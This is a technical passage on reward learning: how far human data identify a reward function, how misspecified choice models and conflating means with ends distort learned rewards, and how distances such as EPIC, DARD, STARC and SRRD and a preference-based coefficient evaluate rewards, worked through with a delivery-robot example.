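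The first term on the right disappears because final states have a potential of 0 or, if the trajectory never ends, because γⁿ shrinks to 0. The return of every trajectory from s₀ therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), whatever the policy.

Suppose a delivery robot takes two steps, from the depot to a bridge and from the bridge to the customer, with a reward of 10 on arrival and γ = 0.9. The return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Shaping with a potential of 5 at the bridge and 0 elsewhere gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for reaching the bridge and 10 − 5 = 5 for going on to the customer, so the return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. If the robot turns back at the bridge, its second reward is −5 and its return is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, the same as without shaping.

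Redistribution over successor states moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R'(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R(s,a,s')]$$

τ(s,a) gives the probability of each next state. The hurried policy, which crashes on 10% of trips, earns the owner 4 on average. A reward of −5 for a fast delivery and 85 for a crash during hurried driving gives the same average, because 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 85 = 4. On the original street, one cannot tell from any policy's expected return that this second reward favours crashes.

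### What unlimited data leave open

The results of Skalse and colleagues differ considerably between data sources:

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| Noisily rational behaviour, with a known noise level | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of short clips | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
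| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of short clips | At least positive scaling and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of rewards and which of them are zero |

Optimal behaviour shows which policy is best but little about how the other policies rank. Careful driving is best whether the owner values a crash at −50 or −100, but whether hurrying is better than staying parked depends on how bad the owner considers a crash. Watching a perfect driver therefore cannot show which of those two policies is worse.

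Mistakes provide more information. The noisily rational model assumes that a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking a and then acting optimally, and β measures how reliably they choose well. For two actions a and b,

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \beta\left(Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)\right)$$

With β = 0.5, a driver who shares the owner's reward chooses careful driving about 20 times as often as hurried driving, since e³ ≈ 20. An observer who knows β can recover the gap of 6 from this ratio. The formula contains only differences, so adding the same amount to every action's value in a state leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how econometricians reached the same conclusion in work on dynamic choice from the 1990s onwards. A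 better algorithm does not help, because the competing rewards produce identically distributed data (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

Noisy comparisons can be more informative than error-free ones for a similar reason. Changing the crash penalty in the designer's proxy from −5 to −50 makes careful driving best instead of hurried driving, but it does not change the order of the outcomes. A person who never makes mistakes therefore gives the same answers under both rewards to every question comparing single outcomes. If people make more mistakes when outcomes are close in value, their error rates reveal the size of the gaps.

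This advantage requires the right model of the noise and a great deal of data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the proxy's gap of 15 between safe delivery and crash produces only about one wrong answer in 3.3 million, which is too few for a learner to measure.

Combining data sources can reduce the ambiguity if they leave different aspects of the reward undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives an example for language models, in which each response has an average reward and a spread. Pairwise preferences alone determine neither, but adding the probability that a response clears each of two set thresholds determines both. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources leave similar aspects undetermined within one environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

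### When the environment changes

If people are noisily rational and the environment stays the same, the remaining ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the learned reward then ranks all policies in the same order as the intended reward. For example, a learner that recovers the shaped bridge reward still sends the robot to the customer.

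Redistribution becomes dangerous when the dynamics change. In rain, as before, the hurried robot crashes on 20% of trips and the careful one on 2%. The redistributed reward, −5 for a fast delivery and 85 for a crash, now averages 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 85 = 13 for the hurried robot.

| Reward | Careful, dry | Hurried, dry | Careful, rain | Hurried, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | −2 |
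| Redistributed | 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 13 |

The two rewards agree in dry weather but lead to opposite policies in rain. Even their shared value of −50 for a crash during careful driving is an assumption, because that transition never happens in dry weather and so the dry-weather data don't constrain its reward.

The figure of 13 could have been any other number. Let d be the reward for a fast delivery and c the reward for a crash during hurried driving. Dry-weather data require 0.9d + 0.1c = 4, and for any x, some values of d and c satisfy both this equation and 0.8d + 0.2c = x. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for every state and action whose transition probabilities change. The change in probabilities can be tiny, although a smaller change requires more extreme rewards to produce the same reversal. The result establishes which rewards remain possible, but it does not show that a learner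 will pick a bad one.

A learner can rule out redistribution by assuming that reward depends only on the state and action. For the delivery robot, the learner could instead assume that a crash is equally bad whatever caused it. Either assumption may be wrong, and the learner cannot test either one with data from the original environment.

Shaping preserves the optimal policy when the dynamics change, but can alter it when the discount factor changes. If the bridge has a potential of −100 and γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is −90 for reaching the bridge and 110 for going from there to the customer. The return is −90 + 0.9 × 110 = 9, as before. If these rewards stay fixed and γ falls to 0.8, the return from delivering is −90 + 0.8 × 110 = −2, so staying at the depot is better, although delivering would still return 8 under the original reward.

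### A wrong model of how people choose

All these results assume that the learner has a correct model of how people turn their values into choices. Suppose a driver values a fast delivery at 12, a safe one at 10 and a crash at −50, but wrongly believes that hurrying causes a crash on only 1% of trips. She expects 0.99 × 12 − 0.5 = 11.38 from hurrying, so she hurries every time. A learner that uses the true rate of 10%, and assumes she does too, infers that her crash value c satisfies 0.9 × 12 + 0.1c ≥ 10, so a crash can be no worse than −8. Observing more of her trips would not correct this estimate, because she would hurry on those too.

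Skalse and Abate show how much error each standard model can tolerate. The noisily rational model correctly identifies the best policies as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. It recovers the full ranking of policies only if any error is confined to the noise level. A model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

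Skalse and Abate prove that slightly different behaviour can imply an entirely different reward. This problem arises for people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes, and Skalse and Abate accept that such people are unlikely. Their result on wrong transition probabilities, the kind of error in the driver example, is harder to dismiss, because the learned reward is not guaranteed to be close to the intended one even when the error is small.

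Trying to learn people's biases from the same behaviour still leaves their reward uncertain, because someone pursuing a strange reward well can look like someone pursuing an ordinary reward badly. Outside information can help distinguish the two. In tennis, for example, researchers can assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, then use the choice of serves to study what the server believes.

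### A feature missing from the reward's description

Suppose the owner also dislikes the robot driving over flower beds, with a penalty of 20, but the reward has features only for delivery, speed and crashes. The owner scores each trip, and half of the fast deliveries in the data cross a flower bed. Fast deliveries then average 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, against 10 for safe ones, so a least-squares fit gives speed a weight of −10. The owner doesn't object to speed, but more trips of the same kind only make this estimate more precise. The robot will drive slowly on streets without flower beds and take any slow shortcut that crosses a flower bed.

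The delivery robot's problem differs from that of the self-driving car that saw dogs only with their walkers. The car already had a feature for dogs, so a few examples of stray dogs would have corrected its reward. No example can teach the delivery robot about flower beds until someone adds a feature for them. In mathematical guarantees, this problem appears as an extra term for approximation error, which does not shrink as more comparisons are collected. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proposes carrying this term through to the final bound when the true reward is not linear in the chosen features.

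### Mistaking means for ends

People's judgements often mix what they want for its own sake with what helps them get it. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a reward that mixes the two even slightly can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

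Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal, and a large value M at the terminal goal. In the common state, "move" reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. From the instrumental goal, "move" leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The agent can also choose "stay" in the common state or at the instrumental goal. They score a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

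The best policy always moves. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 15 + 1 + 1 = 17 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

The instrumental goal is unpleasant but valuable, because the terminal goal comes next. Let V\*(s) be the relative value of a state, meaning how much more than the long-run average the agent can expect to collect from there. Setting the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a relative value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. A proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β (a different quantity from the reliability β above) if, up to scaling and a constant shift,

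$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

At β = 0.12, staying at the instrumental goal earns a proxy reward of 1.13 per step, less than the full cycle's average of 1.24, so the agent keeps moving. At β = 0.13, staying earns 1.31 and the cycle still averages 1.24, so the agent stays forever and its true average reward falls from 1.12 to −1.

The tipping point depends on both parameters:

| M | ε | Smallest β that causes the failure |
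|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 | 63% |
| 20 | 1/15 | 13% |
| 20 | 1/100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1/100 | 1% |

A small ε means a long wait in the common state, so the honest cycle yields little reward per step. When M is large, even a small share of the instrumental goal's value exceeds its penalty of 1.

The severe-misalignment theorem states that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation β > 0, every policy that is optimal under the proxy earns −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. In the proof, ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient. The failure can begin well before those limits, as it does at M = 20. The theorem holds even with slight conflation and a perfect optimiser, but it assumes that the proxy is an exact mixture of reward and value, and it covers only this three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards,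 and leave a more general theorem to future work.

They also show how ordinary feedback could produce such a proxy. Suppose people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in, while the learner assumes they count only the rewards. If each comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant, which completely conflates reward with value. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of the two.

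Potential-based shaping also rewards progress, but it later subtracts that reward. At γ = 0.9, a robot that waits on the bridge, where the potential is 5, loses 0.5 per step. The conflated proxy instead rewards the agent for every step it spends at the instrumental goal. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

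### Scores that depend on the chosen reward

Some of this ambiguity does not affect regret. Shaping lowers the best policy's return and the tested policy's return by the same amount, and redistribution changes neither while the dynamics stay fixed. In the rain example, the hurried policy's regret in dry weather is therefore 6 under both rewards. When it rains, however, its regret is 10.8 under the owner's reward and 0 under the redistributed one. Dry-weather data cannot distinguish the two rewards, so an evaluator who has only that data and reports 10.8 or 0 as the regret in rain under "the true reward" is assuming which reward is correct.

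Software often makes this choice without anyone noticing. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) obtains a unique reward by adding a normalisation constraint, which selects one member from each set of equivalent rewards. The constraint is a convention and adds no evidence about what the person wanted. Evaluators can instead use reward distances that ignore harmless differences, or keep a probability distribution over the candidate rewards. The score still depends on the assumed model of human choice, the list of features and the environment, so a report of regret should state all three. For the hurried policy in rain, an accurate report would give a range of regret that includes both 0 and 10.8.

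## Distances between reward functions

A benchmark for reward learning usually comes with a known reward that serves as the intended one. An evaluator can then use a reward distance to compare a learned reward with it directly, without training a policy. A useful distance ignores changes that do not affect the ranking of policies, such as scaling and potential shaping, but detects changes that alter behaviour. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, covers EPIC and two later distances, DARD and STARC, which were designed to fix faults in EPIC.

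### Subtracting rewards and comparing trained policies

The obvious way to compare two reward functions is to subtract one from the other at every transition and measure the size of the difference. Suppose a delivery robot can stay or move between a depot and a customer at each step, and receives a reward of 10 whenever it goes from the depot to the customer. With γ = 0.9, shaping this reward with a potential of −20 at the customer and 0 at the depot produces a copy that gives −8 for the outward trip and 20 for the trip back.

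| Move | Original | Shaped copy | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depot to customer | 10 | −8 | −10 |
| Customer to depot | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Customer to customer | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The shaped copy ranks all policies exactly as the original does, and the negation ranks them in reverse. Yet the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) from the original is 27 to the shaped copy and only 20 to the negation. Scale also makes this distance misleading. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing any preference, while a tiny reward is very close to its own negation.

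Evaluators have usually assessed learned reward functions indirectly, by training a policy on each one and observing how the policy behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method. It requires a full training run for each reward function, and if the policy does badly, the cause may be the reward function or the training.

A good test result also may not carry over to other environments. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, an agent that ranks them A, C, B will still go to A, so its error shows only when A becomes unreachable and it goes to C instead of B. Gleave and colleagues also built two gridworld rewards that lead to the same policy as long as every move succeeds. When the agent may slip, one of them makes it worth accepting a penalty of 1 to stay clear of a cliff with a penalty of 4. With the rollout method,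 these rewards could wrongly appear equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

### How EPIC works

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It begins by replacing each reward with a canonical form that is the same for all its shaped copies:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s when the action and next state are drawn at random from chosen distributions, and m̄ is the average of m over states, weighted by the same distribution of states. Shaping lowers both the reward for leaving s and m(s) by Φ(s), so subtracting m(s) cancels the potential. The term with m(s′) does the same for the next state, and the last term removes constant shifts.

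For the shuttle robot, let both places be equally likely. Under the original reward, the average reward for leaving the depot is 5, the average for leaving the customer is 0, and the overall average is 2.5. The canonical reward for the outward trip is

$$10 + 0.9 \times 0 - 5 - 0.9 \times 2.5 = 2.75$$

Under the shaped copy the three averages are −4, 11 and 3.5, and the same trip gets

$$-8 + 0.9 \times 11 + 4 - 0.9 \times 3.5 = 2.75$$

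| Move | Original | Shaped copy | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | −2.75 | −2.75 | 2.75 |
| Depot to customer | 2.75 | 2.75 | −2.75 |
| Customer to depot | 2.25 | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| Customer to customer | −2.25 | −2.25 | 2.25 |

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The coverage distribution, a probability distribution over transitions, determines how much each transition counts. The distance is

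$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Positive scaling doesn't change correlation, so the distance reflects only differences in pattern. The original has a correlation of 1 with itself and with the shaped copy, so both distances are 0. Its correlation with the negation is −1, which gives a distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71. Without the canonical form, the original and its shaped copy would have a correlation of −0.65 and a distance of 0.91, making them almost as far apart as the original and its negation.

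Intermediate distances are meaningful too. A reward function that gives 10 for the trip back instead of the trip out is at a distance of 0.10 from the original. That seems right, since a shuttling robot receives the same rewards one step later.

### What EPIC's regret theorem guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Then

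$$V_{R_A}^{\pi_A} - V_{R_A}^{\pi_B} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

The norm ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the reward. K measures how thinly the coverage distribution covers the transitions the two policies make. If a policy is certain to make a particular transition at some time step, and the coverage distribution gives that transition a probability of 1/8, K must be at least 8. With uniform coverage, K never needs to exceed the number of states squared times the number of actions, whatever the dynamics. The theorem therefore applies to environments that nobody has tested, unlike the rollout method.

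The bound can be very loose numerically. For the shuttle robot, uniform coverage gives K = 8, and the norm can be taken as the root-mean-square reward of 5. At a distance of 0.10, the theorem then limits regret to 640, but the best policy's entire return from the depot is only 53. The theorem still guarantees that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does.

### Learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the distance predicts how well policies perform in PointMaze, where a simulated point has to get round a wall to a goal. They learned rewards from synthetic data by four methods: regression on reward labels, preference comparisons, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from demonstrations. They then trained policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They computed the distances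 using coverage distributions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two.

| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
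| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with small distances have good returns in both mazes, and the ranking by distance is the same under every coverage distribution. However, there are only four rewards, and the gap between the good pair and the bad pair is so wide that the experiment hardly tests finer distinctions. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards also did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so judging the rewards by those policies would have hidden the problem with them.

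Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random exploration seldom reaches that state and the expert almost never does, so Mirage scores better than any learned reward under either coverage alone. A policy trained on Mirage goes straight to the mirage state. Mixed coverage exposes the fault because the expert actions get the agent past the wall and the random actions then take it off course.

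The choice of coverage distribution therefore matters. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions broadly, because a narrow distribution misses transitions an optimiser might reach and an extremely broad one puts most of its weight on impossible transitions. But an evaluator who doesn't know where a reward is wrong can't be sure that the distribution covers the transitions where the errors occur.

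"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" compares EPIC with two simpler distances that it also introduces. One correlates the returns of whole episodes, and the other searches for the closest equivalent reward. On a task in which a point accelerates along a line, EPIC put two equivalent rewards less than 0.001 apart, while the simpler methods gave 0.56 and 0.58. Computing one table of distances took 31 hours with the search method and 17 seconds with a rough version of EPIC.

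### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's canonical form averages over all pairs of states, including pairs the agent cannot move between in one step. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since a move that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. But it is a problem for learned rewards, because a neural network's output is arbitrary for moves absent from its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an impossible move in which a home robot teleports across a room.

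Suppose the shuttle robot has to cross a bridge to get from the depot to the customer, and a learned reward is 100 too high for jumping there directly. If the depot, bridge and customer are equally likely, the error lowers the canonical reward of the step from the depot to the bridge by 33 and raises that of the step back by 30, apart from a constant shift that correlation ignores. The error therefore affects the distance, even though it affects no policy because no robot can make the jump.

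DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, uses a model of the environment to choose which transitions to average over:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\,k_T(s,s')$$

The average m_T(s) covers only states that the agent could reach from s in one step. The last term uses k_T(s,s′), the average reward for moving from a state one step after s to a state one step after s′. This average can still include impossible moves, because the second state may not be reachable from the first, but both are close to the transition being scored. The final step, the Pearson distance, is the same as in EPIC.

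Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent steers between moving obstacles, and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. These are the results for the rewards learned in the ordinary way, with random-policy coverage:

| Learned reward | DARD | EPIC | Return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
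| Reacher, regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC assigns a good reward learned by regression about the same distance from the true reward as an unrelated reward. In Reacher, it places the much worse reward closer to the true one. DARD ranks the rewards correctly in both environments, but in Reacher a difference in distance of 0.014 corresponds to a drop in return of more than half, so nobody could have judged the size of the failure from the distance.

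DARD gains accuracy by assuming that the dynamics will stay much the same after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found it unsuitable where neighbouring transitions have almost identical rewards, because the comparison then consists mostly of noise. This happens, for example, when a robot moves in tiny steps and receives more reward the closer it gets to a target. They give no regret bound for DARD.

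### STARC

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not redistribution between an action's possible results, which also preserves the ranking of policies in a fixed environment. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes both. Each member has three parts:

- a canonicalisation function c, which maps two rewards to the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution
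- a norm n, by which the canonical reward is divided to remove its scale
- a metric m, which measures how far apart the two standardised rewards are.

One choice for c is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π can be any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. The result is how much more return the agent can expect from taking action a first than from following π from the start.

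In the one-step delivery robot example, acting at random earns the owner −9 on average. Subtracting this average gives careful, hurried, parked and crashing canonical rewards of 19, 13, 9 and −41. Under the designer's proxy, their canonical rewards are 6.2, 6.5, −3.8 and −8.8. After each list is divided by its Euclidean length, the distance between them is 0.56. The greatest possible distance is 2, so halving gives 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate used a similar halved distance to measure the errors that a wrong model of human choice causes in inverse reinforcement learning.

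Most of the 0.28 comes from parking, which the proxy rewards only slightly more than a crash. The redistributed reward from the previous section has a distance of 0 from the owner's reward in dry weather and 0.13 in rain. EPIC would give a nonzero distance between the two even in dry weather.

### Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret

Skalse and colleagues ask how much could be lost when somebody changes from a policy π₁ to any policy π₂ that the other reward rates at least as highly. A distance d is sound if, for some positive constant U and all such pairs,

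$$V_1^{\pi_1} - V_1^{\pi_2} \le U\left(\max_\pi V_1^{\pi} - \min_\pi V_1^{\pi}\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

The loss is measured under R₁, and the two policies must satisfy V₂(π₂) ≥ V₂(π₁). The bracketed term is the range of returns available under R₁, so soundness limits the loss as a fraction of that range.

A distance is complete if, for some positive constant L, there is always at least one such pair with

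$$V_1^{\pi_1} - V_1^{\pi_2} \ge L\left(\max_\pi V_1^{\pi} - \min_\pi V_1^{\pi}\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

Soundness means that a small distance rules out a large loss. Completeness means that a large distance always reflects a possibility of loss, so a harmless reward never gets a large distance. Completeness also requires a distance of 0 between any two rewards that are each indifferent between all policies.

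This regret can be far larger than the regret of a policy that is optimal under the proxy. The hurried policy, which is optimal under the proxy, loses only 10% of the range. A policy that hurries on a third of trips and crashes on the rest has a proxy return of 0.1, slightly above the parked policy's 0, but an intended return of −32. Switching from the parked policy to this one improves the proxy return but loses 53% of the range. The wider definition is relevant in practice because a training run that stops early may not reach the optimum.

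Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete in any environment with finitely many states and actions. They also prove that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. No other distance can therefore improve much on STARC under this definition of regret, though the choice of c, n and m still affects accuracy. Soundness and completeness require only that U and L exist, so a distance of 0.28 does not by itself translate into a percentage of regret.

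### Whether EPIC bounds the right regret

The theorem of Gleave and colleagues is correct, and Skalse and colleagues extend it from optimal policies to any pair of policies in which R₂ rates the second at least as highly as the first. They object to the norm ‖R_A‖₂ on the theorem's right-hand side. A reward can have a huge norm even when all policies have similar returns, and the theorem then allows a loss as large as the full gap in return between the best and worst policies. They prove that EPIC is not sound, whatever the environment's dynamics.

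The delivery robot shows how this happens. We can add the same redistribution to the owner's reward and to the proxy, with a large bonus X for a crash during hurried driving and a penalty of X/9 for each fast delivery. In dry weather the bonus and penalty cancel on average, so no policy's return changes and the 53% loss is still possible. But as X grows, the added part dominates both rewards, so their correlation approaches 1 and the EPIC distance approaches 0. The EPIC theorem still holds because the norm grows with X.

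EPIC gives no lower bound on regret either. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that no distance could give one in arbitrary environments. If the environment moves to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies perform equally well and regret is zero for any pair of rewards. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the dynamics in advance.

STARC's guarantee is more useful to an evaluator who knows where the agent will run. If the dynamics may change, the criticism of EPIC is weaker, because the bonus for crashing no longer cancels in rain. An evaluator could recompute STARC with the new dynamics, but would need to know them in advance.

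### Correlation with regret

To compare the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of rewards. They measured how closely each of 223 distances tracked regret:

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, Euclidean norm and metric | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, sums of absolute values instead | 0.873 |

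VAL did better than EPIC's canonical form for 40 of 42 combinations of norm and metric. A bad combination can make a distance a poor predictor of regret, and one pairing with EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052. The experiment measured regret only for optimal policies, so STARC's advantage does not depend on the wider definition of regret that its inventors prefer. However, the environments were small and random, very different from robot control, and the rewards were random rather than learned.

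Estimates in the continuous Reacher environment were less accurate. The sampled distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, when it should be 0. The distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward, which should be at 2. These distances are in the expected order, but their sizes are not usable. Skalse and colleagues think the errors arise because the estimate sums absolute values, so noise always increases it.

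### When most transitions are missing

Data often contain only a small fraction of the transitions that a canonical form requires. On a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and end, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) use an eight-state example to show how missing transitions affect EPIC. They shaped a constant reward at random 1,000 times and computed the canonical reward of one transition, which should have been the same every time. It was the same with complete data, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

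Their replacement, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds more averages to the canonical form and takes most of them over the kinds of transition that the data contain. They prove that if the data include nearly all the transitions that follow the environment's own dynamics, the upper limit on SRRD's leftover shaping error is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. On 20 × 20 grids where the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, SRRD was much better at recognising shaped copies than EPIC, which did hardly better than plain correlation.

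Nyanhongo and colleagues then used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, in settings that ranged from StarCraft II to hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. With StarCraft game scores as rewards, for example, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for EPIC. The experiment did not measure regret, so it does not show how well the distances predict it. The researchers left out STARC because VAL needs the value of a policy in every state, and estimating that can take about as much computation as the policy training that reward distances are supposed to avoid.

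### The need for a reference reward

All these distances require a reference reward. Gleave and colleagues say that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks, and suggest that benchmark makers fit a stand-in reward to a large set of human data. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true one. Using this bound still requires establishing how close the stand-in is to the true reward.

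They also suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster. This would catch the occasional faulty training run, but not a mistake that all the methods share, such as the missing feature for flower beds.

A distance can also serve as a training objective. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC this way to learn rewards from video. A low distance to the same target reward is then weaker evidence of quality, because the learned reward was trained to reduce it.

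The survey treats a lower EPIC distance to the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found no such pattern among rewards from systems in which a language model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, the rewards from four such systems were 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's reference reward, while random rewards were 0.65 away. But among the rewards the systems wrote, the rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08, and on four locomotion and reaching tasks it was +0.08. Five rounds of revision on the manipulation tasks brought the reward significantly closer to the reference in only 1 of 40 system-task combinations, and took it further away in 10.

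Several things could explain this. A reward with a large EPIC distance can still train a good policy, and the learner had a fixed budget, so a reward that was easy to learn from may have beaten a more faithful one. The coverage came from a competent policy, and Mirage looked harmless under that kind of narrow coverage. The rewards also fell in a fairly narrow range, which makes a correlation harder to find. On this evidence, EPIC can separate a sensible reward from a random one, but an evaluator should not use it to choose between sensible ones.

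The reference reward may also be wrong. In the same study, 9 of 67 policies trained for simulated humanoid robots reached at least 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling. Both raters, who had co-written the paper, judged all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped backwards scored about as well. A learned reward at distance 0 from that reference could still score hopping highly. Measures based on people's rankings don't need a reference reward, but they depend on the quality of those rankings.

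## Agreement between a reward and human rankings

An owner who cannot assign a number to a crash can usually still say which of two trips they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which uses these preferences to score a reward function without a reference reward and without training a policy. The coefficient is 1 when the reward orders every pair of trajectories as the person does and −1 when it reverses every pair.

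### Computing the coefficient

The evaluator shows a person pairs of trajectories and records which one they prefer, or that they have no preference. The items can also be mixtures, such as 90% fast deliveries and 10% crashes, so a person can rank whole policies. The evaluator then orders the same pairs by expected return under the candidate reward and discount factor, and counts four kinds of pair:

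- P is the number of concordant pairs, which the person and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number of discordant pairs, which they put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties.
- Y₀ is the number of pairs that only the person ties.

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

This is Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties. The person doesn't have to compare every pair, but their preferences must be transitive (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C). An all-zero reward has no score, because it ties every pair and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

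The delivery robot's four outcomes form six pairs. The owner and the proxy agree on five of them. The owner ties the remaining pair, safe against fast delivery, while the proxy prefers the fast one. So P = 5, Q = 0, X₀ = 0 and Y₀ = 1:

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{5 \times 6}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.91$$

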